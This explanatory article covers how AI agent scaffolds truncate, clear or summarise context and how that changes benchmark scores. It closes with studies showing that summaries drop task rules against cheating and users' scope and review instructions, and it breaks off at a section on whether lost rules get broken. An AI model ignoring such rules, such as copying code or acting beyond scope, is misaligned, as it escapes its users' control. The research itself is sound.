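# How memory and context management change the measured performance of AI agents

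## How an agent's context is managed during an evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It runs a command, opens a file or searches the web, reads the result and chooses its next action. The software around the model supplies the tools and controls what text the model sees at each step and when the run stops. This software is usually called a scaffold, though many writers call it a harness. Researchers evaluate an agent by running it on a set of tasks with checkable outcomes and counting the successes. On a long task, the agent produces more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to drop, shorten or store some of it. These choices can change how many tasks the same model solves.

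Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of the company's coding agent, notes that both the input and the output count towards this limit. A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so if it needs information from ten steps ago, that information has to be in its input again.

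### The agent loop

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how little code an agent needs. The loop in UK AISI's *Custom Agents* runs as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the whole message history. At the start this holds only some general instructions (the system message) and the task.
2. The model replies, usually with a tool call, such as a request to run a command. The scaffold appends the reply to the history.
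3. The scaffold runs the tool and appends the result.
4. The scaffold returns to the first step, and goes on until a reply contains no tool call.

UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that Inspect's standard agent, `react()`, runs until the model calls a special submit tool, because models sometimes stop calling tools by accident.

The history only grows, and tool results can make it grow very fast. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, logged an agent comparing eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. The first call sent 1,058 tokens. The agent then opened four articles at once, so the second call sent 166,043, and the fourth sent 332,821. File contents made up 96% of the final context, and the agent's own text under 2%. The agent finished in five calls with a window of a million tokens, but with a window of 200,000 the same run would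 have stopped after three, because the provider's server rejects a request that is too long.

Scaffolds often shorten the history well before that point, partly to reduce cost and partly because a model recalls details less reliably as its context gets longer, even when the context still contains everything it needs. Researchers call this decline context rot.

### One small run, shortened in different ways

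In an invented example, a model with a context window of 20,000 tokens (real windows commonly hold 200,000 to a million) must fix a billing program so that all its tests pass. The instructions and the task take 1,000 tokens. Each reply takes 500, including 300 of private reasoning, which the model writes before its visible answer.

| Step | Action | Result | Tokens in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open billing.py | The code, with a comment that invoices from before 2019 keep an older rounding rule | 6,000 |
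| 2 | Run the tests | Three failures, all on invoices in yen | 3,000 |
| 3 | Open currency.py | The code rounds yen to two decimal places | 5,000 |
| 4 | Correct the rounding, rerun the tests | One failure remains; the output does not show the invoice's date | 2,500 |

The history is now 19,500 tokens long, and one more reply of the usual length would fill the window. Nobody knows yet that the agent will need the comment from step 1 after it looks up the failing invoice in step 5 and finds that the invoice dates from 2018.

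Truncation drops the oldest part of the history without summarising it. If the scaffold keeps the task and the last six of the eight messages that follow it, it drops step 1, leaving 13,000 tokens. This removes the comment and any record that the agent opened billing.py.

Tool-result clearing (also called observation masking or pruning) replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call. If it clears only the oldest result, about 13,500 tokens remain. The context still includes the call that opened billing.py in step 1, so the model can open the file again, which adds another 6,000 tokens. Isabella He counts clearing among the safest methods because an agent can usually fetch a file again. But if a web page has changed since the agent first read it, fetching it again won't recover the original result.

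Compaction replaces older parts of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. Here the model might see the 1,000 tokens of instructions and task plus an 800-token summary. (Inspect's documentation also uses "compaction" for truncation and clearing, but the word more often has this narrower meaning.) The comment survives only if the summary includes it, and the summary is written before the 2018 invoice turns up. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as predicting what will be relevant later, without access to the future. It distinguishes omissions, where the summary leaves out something the agent later needs, from commissions, where the summary adds or alters something. In one example of an omission, an agent was checking three candidate answers, the summary listed only two, and the missing one was correct. Nothing signals such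 an error when it happens, because every later step starts from the summary and is consistent with it.

A scaffold can also save a full copy of the history to disk before it compacts. The model still receives only about 1,800 tokens, plus a line naming the file, but the agent could recover the comment by searching the file for "rounding". This works only if the agent thinks to search and picks a word that matches. Inspect keeps every message of a run in the evaluator's own log after compaction, as UK AISI's *Compaction* points out, but the model receives only the shortened version.

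Notes are the more selective option. Before the scaffold shortens anything, the model writes what it considers important to a file. In this example, the note takes perhaps 100 tokens and says that the yen fix is in currency.py and that invoices from before 2019 round differently. When the model later opens the file, the note re-enters the context. Notes, logs and saved histories are all external memory, and retrieval means searching them and putting the matching parts back into the context. Chen and colleagues point out that storage can preserve everything, but something must still choose what to bring back, and that choice becomes brittle when the store holds many similar fragments. Notes add a second weak point, because the model chooses what to write down and can't predict what it will need any better than the writer of a summary can.

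### Retained reasoning

Suppose that before the edit in step 4, the model used its 300 tokens of private reasoning to establish that the program rounds in two places and that only one is safe to change. In its visible reply, it says only that it will edit currency.py. If the scaffold discards the reasoning, later calls include the edit but not the reason for it. When the last failure makes rounding relevant again, the model has to work the problem out again, which uses more tokens and may lead to a different answer. A scaffold that retains reasoning avoids this repetition by keeping the earlier reasoning in the model's input, but the context fills sooner.

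In Inspect, the evaluator controls this through a setting with four values, none, last, all and auto, with auto as the default, according to UK AISI's *Reasoning*. Clearing earlier results interferes with this setting. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* says that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic (GPT-6.2 and later, Claude Fable 5.1 and later, and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku on Anthropic's own service) tie reasoning to the conversation before it. If a scaffold edits an earlier message, these models drop the reasoning after the edit and may redo it. In the billing run, the model would therefore lose its reasoning from steps 2, 3 and 4 if the result of step 1 were blanked, even though clearing is meant by default to keep the latest turn's reasoning.

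### The settings an evaluator chooses

Inspect's documented defaults give an idea of how many decisions sit behind a single number.

| Setting | Default in Inspect | What the evaluator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 90% of the context window | Any percentage or token count |
| Recommended method | The provider's own compaction where it exists, otherwise a summary | Summary, clearing or truncation alone |
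| Writer of the summary | The model under test | Any other model, or the prompt |
| Kept word for word beside a summary | System messages and the task | Extra instructions on what to preserve |
| Kept by clearing | The last three tool results, all tool calls, the latest turn's reasoning | Any number; some tools can be exempt |
| Kept by truncation | System messages, the task and 80% of the other messages | Any share |
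| Files that persist | Notes in a memories folder, if the agent has the memory tool | Tool present or absent; warning on or off |

When the memory tool and the warning are both enabled, the model receives a message as compaction approaches, prompting it to save key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps. After compaction, the scaffold removes the saved text from the history but leaves a record of what the model saved.

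Inspect's two built-in agents manage context very differently by default. In UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, `react()` uses neither compaction nor truncation unless the evaluator asks for it, so a run ends when the context window is full. The newer `deepagent()` has automatic compaction and a memory tool turned on by default. Readers who know only that an evaluation was run in Inspect therefore can't tell how the agent's context was managed.

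Provider compaction is harder to inspect than the other methods because it runs on the company's servers and returns an encrypted result that an evaluator cannot read. Only OpenAI and Anthropic currently offer it within Inspect. OpenAI's version preserves the user's messages, but Anthropic's encodes them in the compacted block, so the exact wording of the task may be lost.

The number of tokens that triggers compaction also varies widely. A 90% threshold means 900,000 tokens for a model with a million-token window, but Anthropic's own interface compacts at 150,000 by default, as Isabella He documents. Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. If Inspect cannot find a model's window size in its database, it assumes 128,000 tokens and prints a warning. A 90% threshold would then trigger compaction at about 115,000 tokens, whatever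 the window's true size.

Defaults also change over time. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in September the standard summary became more detailed, preserving code snippets, user messages and security-relevant constraints. In October the institute fixed a bug in Inspect that counted replayed reasoning twice, which had made compaction start too early on OpenAI's reasoning models. Two evaluations run a few months apart with the same settings may therefore have managed context differently.

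The last setting is the token budget, the total number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt, which is easy to confuse with the context window. The four calls in the billing run had inputs of 1,000, 7,500, 11,000 and 16,500 tokens and outputs of 500 each, for a total of 38,000. This is nearly twice the length of the history because each call's input includes what came before. By default, Inspect's limit counts all 38,000. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* also describes a limit on output alone, which would count 2,000, and weighted formulas. With input at a tenth of its weight, the run would count as 5,600. A budget of "a million tokens" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which tokens count. Inspect still scores an attempt that hits its limit, though nearly always as incorrect.

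Compaction lets an agent take more steps on the same budget, even after counting the extra call that writes the summary. The fifth call would read 19,500 tokens without compaction and about 1,800 after a summary. Without compaction, the agent stops when its context window is full, even if it has budget left.

### What a score depends on

All this can go into one expression. Write *m* for the model, *s* for the scaffold with all its context settings, *b* for the budget and *T* for the set of tasks. Then

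score = *f*(*m*, *s*, *b*, *T*),

where *f* is the chance of success averaged over the tasks in *T*. To find the effect of context management, an experimenter holds *m*, *b* and *T* fixed and compares *f*(*m*, *s₂*, *b*, *T*) with *f*(*m*, *s₁*, *b*, *T*). The difference can be large or close to nothing, and it need not be the same for every model. If a change of scaffold lifts one model by ten points and another by two, there is a model-scaffold interaction of eight points, and the order of the two models may depend on which scaffold the evaluator picked. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, scaffold, budget or training. A score from a poorly chosen *s* or a small *b* is a lower bound on that best performance, and it may be a loose one.

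An evaluation only estimates *f*. A model's output is partly random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the tasks are a sample of the work that matters. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For an agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval is roughly 31% to 50% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for pass-or-fail results that Inspect now includes. If a second scaffold solves 46 tasks from a separate sample of 100, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because a task that is hard under one tends to be hard under the other. Running each task several times averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't correct for a set of tasks that is too small or unrepresentative.

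Some evaluators convert success rates into a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which they predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate, often 50%. They time people on each task, fit a curve of the agent's success against the human time, and read off the length at which the curve crosses that rate. A common form of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

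where *t* is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* equals one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon inherits every dependence of the score. It may be especially exposed to context settings, because the longest tasks are often the ones that overflow the window.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Frameworks define it by what a model can do, but evaluators can measure only *f*. For example, if a company's warning sign is a model solving half of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solves 45% with one scaffold and 55% with another would trigger the warning only if evaluators used the second scaffold.

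## Experiments that change only how old context is shortened

Published evaluations rarely change only the rule for shortening the history. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) points out that they tend to change the scaffold, the prompts and the model as well. The experiments that do isolate shortening seem at first to contradict each other. In one, an agent scored about as well when it compacted its history fifteen times per run as when it compacted twice. In another, after a single compaction, agents failed more than two-fifths of the tasks they had previously solved in all three attempts.

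### Five ways to compact in one scaffold

The reassuring result comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran every agent in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding, and replaced only its compaction step. By default, OpenCode has the model summarise its history, then continues with only the system message, the summary and an instruction to carry on. The task prompt itself disappears unless the summary restates it. Salle and colleagues compared this default with four alternatives:

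- Clear old tool results after every turn, keeping roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of them, and summarise only if the context fills anyway.
- Summarise as usual, but first save the full history to a file that the agent can open.
- Remove the model's reasoning from all but the last ten turns before summarising.
- Have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

The tasks take hours. PaperBench asks an agent to write the code needed to replicate a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a particular test. The researchers also moved the trigger for compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, which changed the average number of compactions per run a great deal:

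| Trigger (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 200,000 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged one compaction per run at most, so its results reveal little.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored roughly the same at every trigger. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest trigger and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, where it matched the other models. The PaperBench score is the weighted share of a grading rubric that the agent's code satisfies. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.3-Codex's score hardly changed. PostTrainBench results varied too much from run to run to support a conclusion.

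None of the four alternatives clearly beat the default summary, and some lowered scores, depending on the model. At the 160,000-token trigger, discarding old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to GPT-5.3-Codex or Opus 4.6. Using summaries written by Haiku also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while any change for Opus 4.6 was within the margin of error. Opus may be better at working from Haiku's summaries because both models come from Anthropic. Clearing tool results made little difference to any model on PaperBench. On ProgramBench, no method had a significant effect.

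The samples behind these figures are small. Salle and colleagues ran each task twice per setting, using three of PaperBench's twenty papers, two ProgramBench programs and six pairings of a base model with a test in PostTrainBench. Each figure for one model in one setting therefore averages six runs on PaperBench, four on ProgramBench and twelve on PostTrainBench. If PaperBench scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, an illustrative value, the difference between two six-run averages would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.11 (11 points). Six runs per setting could then reveal a loss of 16 points but not one of five. The flat results are somewhat more trustworthy than this suggests because they repeat across six triggers. The scores also exclude attempts that ended without a valid submission, which were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no compaction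 method produced more of them for every model.

GPT-5.3-Codex compacted more often than GPT-5.4 at the lowest trigger, which may partly explain why only its performance fell, but Salle and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation. When they grouped runs by number of compactions, GPT-5.4's score held steady even after sixteen or more, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex's had fallen by about 0.10. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't set the number of compactions, and a run that is going badly tends to last longer and compact more. They suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that developers may have trained the models with million-token windows on more examples of resuming work from a summary, but their data can't separate these two explanations.

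### Cutting successful runs in two

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Slipstream, started from runs that had already succeeded. A fixed agent attempted each candidate task three times, and the researchers kept only the tasks it solved every time. This left 79 web-research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, 96 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, which checks each fix by running tests, and 25 office tasks from an internal suite.

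For each task, the researchers cut one successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. One of twelve models then compressed everything before the cut to about 10% of its length in characters. The agent resumed with the original task, the compressed history and any files as they stood at the cut, and could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. The researchers ran three continuations from each compressed history.

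On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries written by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and worst with those written by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). Within each type of task, the agent was the same whichever model wrote the summaries, so the difference of more than 22 points comes from the summaries.

Later cuts made search tasks harder and coding tasks easier, a difference that the averages don't show. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with no summary. For coding tasks, they did this both from the original repository and from the repository as the agent had edited it before the cut.

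| Success rate (%) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding, edited files, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, edited files and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Search, no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

(The rows with a summary average over all twelve compressors. Each column covers different tasks, about 30 of each kind.)

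At the latest cut, the edited files alone raised coding success from 15.6% to 71.9%. The summary added another 14 points there, but none at the earliest cut. In the search tasks, only the text in the context persists between steps, so the summary had to include everything the agent had found. It raised success by 26 or 27 points at every cut, but the agent still failed about two-thirds of the tasks when the cut came late.

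The researchers also had a model, GPT-5.6-Sol, list the information that each task still required at the cut, about 28 items per task, and check the summaries against the list. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted nearly 6%. Among failed continuations, the share that repeated completed work was 18 percentage points higher when the summary lacked an important fact. The summary presented a guess as settled in 57% of the failed continuations that stopped early with a wrong or incomplete answer, compared with 46% of those that ran out of steps. These comparisons cover only failures. Since nearly a third of the items were missing or wrong, many successful continuations must also have started from flawed summaries, so an error in a failed continuation's summary did not necessarily cause the failure.

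### Why the results differ

The length of the summary explains part of the gap. The complete runs in CompAct-Bench average only 8,800 tokens for coding and 35,300 for search, so a real scaffold would normally have no reason to compact them. A tenth of an early coding history is about 230 tokens, the length of a long paragraph. OpenCode's prompt specifies a concise summary but sets no length. A summary that kept only 3% of a 160,000-token history would still have 4,800 tokens, so the percentage kept is a poor guide to how severe a compaction is. Whether the summary has room for the facts that the rest of the run will need matters more.

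CompAct-Bench also limits agents much more tightly than PaperBench does. A PaperBench agent has ten hours and can take time to reread some files, whereas in CompAct-Bench the number of steps is fixed, so rediscovering something leaves fewer steps for the rest of the task. In each type of task, more than 91% of failed continuations used all their steps. The first row of the table shows the effect of the limit alone. An agent that started coding tasks from scratch with three-quarters of the original run's steps solved 48.5% of them, though it had solved every one three times without that limit.

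CompAct-Bench has no trial in which the agent continues with its full history under the same limit, so the 56.7% result doesn't show that compaction caused a loss of 43 points. Some of those continuations would have run out of steps anyway. Selecting tasks that the agent solved three times also doesn't guarantee a fourth success. A task that an agent solves 80% of the time will pass that filter about half the time, and the agent will still fail one in five further attempts. Comparing different summary writers, or runs with and without a summary, avoids both problems.

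The largest difference is probably whether the agent's progress survives outside its context. All three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks have a fixed goal and leave the agent's work on disk, so after a compaction the agent can open its files and see what it has built. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly, and the coding half of CompAct-Bench fits the description. Among coding tasks cut at the 75% point, the agent finished 93% of those in which it had already edited a file and 41% of those in which it hadn't. Part of that gap may exist because agents reach an edit sooner on easier tasks, but the runs without summaries support the same conclusion.

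Compaction should therefore lower scores only slightly when the agent can look up most of what it loses, has the budget to do so, and needs only a few other facts, which fit in the summary. It should lower scores most when many findings matter and exist only in the context. GPT-5.3-Codex's results on PaperBench suggest that this rule is not fully reliable. Its code was on disk as well, and it still scored 22 points lower with frequent compaction. Files show what an agent has done but often not why, and models seem to differ in how well they resume work after compaction.

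Salle and colleagues contrast tasks that tolerate compaction with tasks that don't, using two scores from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). A GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where an answer depends on a few documents among a thousand, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. A sensible explanation is that a short summary can keep the few documents that matter but can't preserve all the entries OOLONG-Pairs requires.

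GPT-5 also scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs when it read the whole list without compaction, so the second score is not a loss from compaction. The inputs are about 32,000 tokens long and fit easily in GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so the compacting agent may never have had to shorten them. On the related OOLONG test, in which an answer depends on almost every line, the agent scored 46.0 with compaction and 44.0 without. Zhang and colleagues got better results on OOLONG-Pairs with a scaffold that kept the text outside the context and let GPT-5 write code to process it piece by piece. It scored 58.0, and 76.0 when they let these calls nest more deeply. The contrast shows where summaries are of no use, but the search tasks in CompAct-Bench are better evidence that compaction does damage.

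### When the alternative is to stop

Every agent in Salle and colleagues' experiment could continue working after its context filled. Shortening looks far more valuable when compared with an agent that stops when its window is full, as Inspect's `react()` agent does by default.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a purpose-built scaffold, with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. It compared no context management with four methods: clearing old tool results, clearing them but keeping a way to retrieve them, summarising, and a staged method that clears first and summarises only if clearing isn't enough. The figures below are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that each model solved with no management and with the staged method.

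| Model | 32K window, none | 32K window, staged | 128K window, none | 128K window, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Averaged over the models and the four methods, context management raised scores by 35.7 points at a context limit of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. As the limit rose, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 79% to 9%, so most of the benefit came from letting the agent finish. The four methods had similar scores, but the staged method cost the least on average.

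Without context management, the smallest window (32,000 tokens) even reversed the order of the largest and smallest Nemotron models. An evaluation of only these unmanaged agents would have ranked the largest model last of the four. The staged method more than doubled the number of tasks the largest model solved, but the model still scored about ten points lower at 32,000 tokens than at 128,000 with the same method.

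*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar pattern when several changes were made together. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. One version of the scaffold kept the full transcript and stopped when it no longer fit in the context. The other version began shortening older tool results by fixed rules when the context was half full. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of the others.

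With a window of 20,480 tokens, shortening old context raised the number of complete solutions on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72, and the average share of required tests that the agent repaired from 28% to 49%. Solutions rose from 76 to 87 at 43,008 tokens and went from 102 to 101 at 262,144. Shortening in the smallest window therefore added about half as many solutions as expanding that window to the largest size. The same shortening also helped three other models, though the share of required tests repaired rose by 20 percentage points for Devstral and only 6 for Nemotron.

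These gains can't all be attributed to shortening, because the second version also reminded the model to change course when it repeated itself and intercepted a few predictable command errors. Lewis didn't test these parts separately. On FeatureBench, a harder set of coding tasks, the combined changes raised the share of repaired tests from 24% to 31% even at 262,144 tokens, where fewer than 1% of runs filled the window. This suggests that the other parts sometimes matter, although the two versions in that comparison came from different stages of the scaffold's development. On the 169 tasks in the smallest window, the managed agents also took about twice as many turns, because they kept working past the point where the others stopped. Each task had one run per version.

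*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* reports a comparable gain on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Compaction raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on long sessions by 12.3 points. The p-value was 0.043, only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

### Clearing old results or summarising them

Before these studies, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) had asked in *The Complexity Trap* whether summaries were worth the trouble. Tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn in their coding agent, so masking them frees most of the space. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. One version kept the full history, another masked every tool output older than ten turns, and the third summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten whole.

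| Tasks solved (%) | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three to four points. In four of the five rows, choosing between masking and summarising made no significant difference to the success rate. Both methods cut the cost by 40% or more in every row except Qwen3-32B with thinking. Masking was usually slightly cheaper because it needs no extra call to write a summary. The result has held up fairly well, since Fan and colleagues and Salle and colleagues also found that clearing did about as well as summarising.

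Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is the exception. It lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, both statistically significant. The full history fit easily in its million-token window, so shortening could only remove information or distractions. Masking keeps the agent's earlier reasoning and summarising does not, which might explain why summaries lowered the score more. But Qwen3-32B with thinking lost nothing with either method, and Lindenbauer and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

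Keeping old context can also make an agent perform worse. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fills in expense reports through on-screen forms. Each tool response contains a snapshot of a form, which goes out of date as the agent works. With its full history, the agent completed 71.0% of the itemisation and made errors by acting on outdated snapshots. Keeping only the latest five tool calls raised completion to 79.0%, but the agent then tended to stop too soon because it had lost track of what it had done. Adding a short summary of earlier progress raised completion to 91.6%.

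### Who writes the summary

If summaries matter, better ones should raise the score even when the agent doing the work stays the same. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompactionRL* by varying which model wrote the summaries for GLM-4.7-Flash on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The highest and lowest scores differ by 6.5 points, or 13 tasks. For two separate samples of 200, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points. Using the same tasks narrows it, but the evidence for this difference is still modest.

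The runs averaged only about one compaction each, which may be why the range is smaller than in CompAct-Bench or in Salle and colleagues' test of Haiku. Evaluators sometimes use a cheaper model to write the summaries, and choosing that model for convenience can clearly lower scores in some settings.

Li and colleagues then trained models both to write summaries and to work from them, rewarding both for the final result of the task. Their results are the best evidence that tolerance of compaction depends on training. After ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 52.5% of the tasks in a single 64,000-token window. Turning compaction on for the same trained model lowered this to 48.2%, even though it gave the agent more room. The larger GLM-4.5-Air, after the same kind of training, improved from 58.3% to 62.5% when compaction was turned on. When the researchers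 included compaction in the training, GLM-4.7-Flash reached 56.0% and GLM-4.5-Air reached 66.4%. The trained GLM-4.5-Air also did better with an 80,000-token window and compaction than with an uninterrupted 160,000-token window, where it solved 61.8%.

Before any of this reinforcement learning, GLM-4.5-Air scored practically the same with compaction (59.8%) as without it (59.5%), so the later difference came from training. Compaction didn't lower GPT-5.4's score in OpenCode either. Developers have begun to train their production models with compaction. Li and colleagues' method was used to train GLM-5.2, and Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, includes summarization in the training of its own model. Outside evaluators who shorten context differently may therefore be testing such models under conditions they weren't trained for.

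### What this design can and cannot establish

When only the shortening rule changes, any difference in scores larger than the noise must come from that rule. A comparison of whole scaffolds cannot isolate the cause this way, but each result still applies only to one model, one set of tasks and one baseline. Clearing old tool results raised the largest Nemotron model's score by 45 points in a 32,000-token window, where runs would otherwise usually have stopped. Masking them lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking by 4 points, because the baseline in that experiment kept everything. Compaction therefore has no general effect that carries over from one evaluation to another, and these experiments are not yet enough to predict how large the effect will be for a new model.

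Small effects are hard to measure. When success rates are near 50%, estimating a difference to within three points takes about 2,100 attempts in each arm if the arms use separate samples. Running both arms on the same tasks reduces that number, but six runs are still far too few. The flat lines for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are good evidence against a collapse under repeated compaction, but only weak evidence against a loss of a few points, which could still decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

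Salle and colleagues also tested only triggers between 16% and 38% of a million-token window. They left out higher triggers because these tasks would rarely have reached them. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model works close to the limit of a very large window, or when a run lasts long enough to fill one many times. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that Fan and colleagues, who varied the window most systematically, didn't separate information that an agent can look up again from information it can't. The best explanation of when compaction is harmless depends on that distinction, and so far the evidence for that explanation comes mostly from comparing different kinds of task.

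The benchmarks measure whether the agent finished the job, so a summary can omit a rule about how to do the job without changing the score.

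## Task rules and user instructions lost in summaries

The task prompt in ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark, sets three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent can recover its progress from its files, but the rules appear only in the task prompt, so in OpenCode the agent keeps them only if the summary restates them. The score depends on how the rebuilt program behaves in tests, so it can stay the same even if the agent loses every rule.

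### How often summaries lose rules

Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check the summaries from their ProgramBench runs for the three rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. OpenCode's summary prompt tells the model to include constraints that should persist, but each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped stays missing. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's judgments and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, Sonnet marked a rule as present and the researcher marked it as missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

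Summaries written by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Opus never omitted all three. This difference between models probably explains part of the rise in omissions over time, because the GPT models compact more often than Opus and so produce most of the late summaries. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of task scores not reflecting the loss. Its scores held steady under repeated compaction, although its average summary contained fewer than half of the rules.

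Real users give more varied instructions, often in the middle of a session. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints overall. They lost only 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9% of process instructions (how to work, such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone). An agent can often infer a feature requirement from the code it has written, but not an instruction to pause for review.

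There were only 39 process instructions, so the 95% interval for their loss rate runs from about 23% to 52%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the overall loss was 24.5%, with the same gap between features and the other two categories. These figures measure loss after a single summary. If process instructions survived every summary at the same 64% rate, about one in nine would remain after five.

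In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses in a more controlled test. They wrote 15 instructions, such as to draft emails but never send them, and put one at a time into the first user message of a history about 100,000 tokens long. They used 50 histories each of chat, tool use and web research. After one compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the instruction was still there, and on average 17% survived.

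That average combines very different methods. Two of them write no summary (one keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual words) and retained almost none of the instructions. Averaged over the three kinds of history, summaries by open-weight models retained 9% of the instructions, and summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested on longer histories, retained 50%. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% on research histories and 7% on chats.

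The compaction was also simulated. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, and each tool-use history about seven. A model summarising these joined conversations could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date, even though it was worded to apply for the rest of the session. The research histories for the open-weight models came from single, unbroken runs, yet these models still retained only 1% to 20% of the instructions. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real bug reports and feature requests, using the histories of the agents that had worked on those reports and requests. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. But every history went through only one compaction, and most of the models that wrote the summaries were weaker than those in current products. Neither this 17% nor the 81% from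 SWE-chat is a general rate for how often instructions survive compaction.

### Whether a lost rule becomes a broken rule

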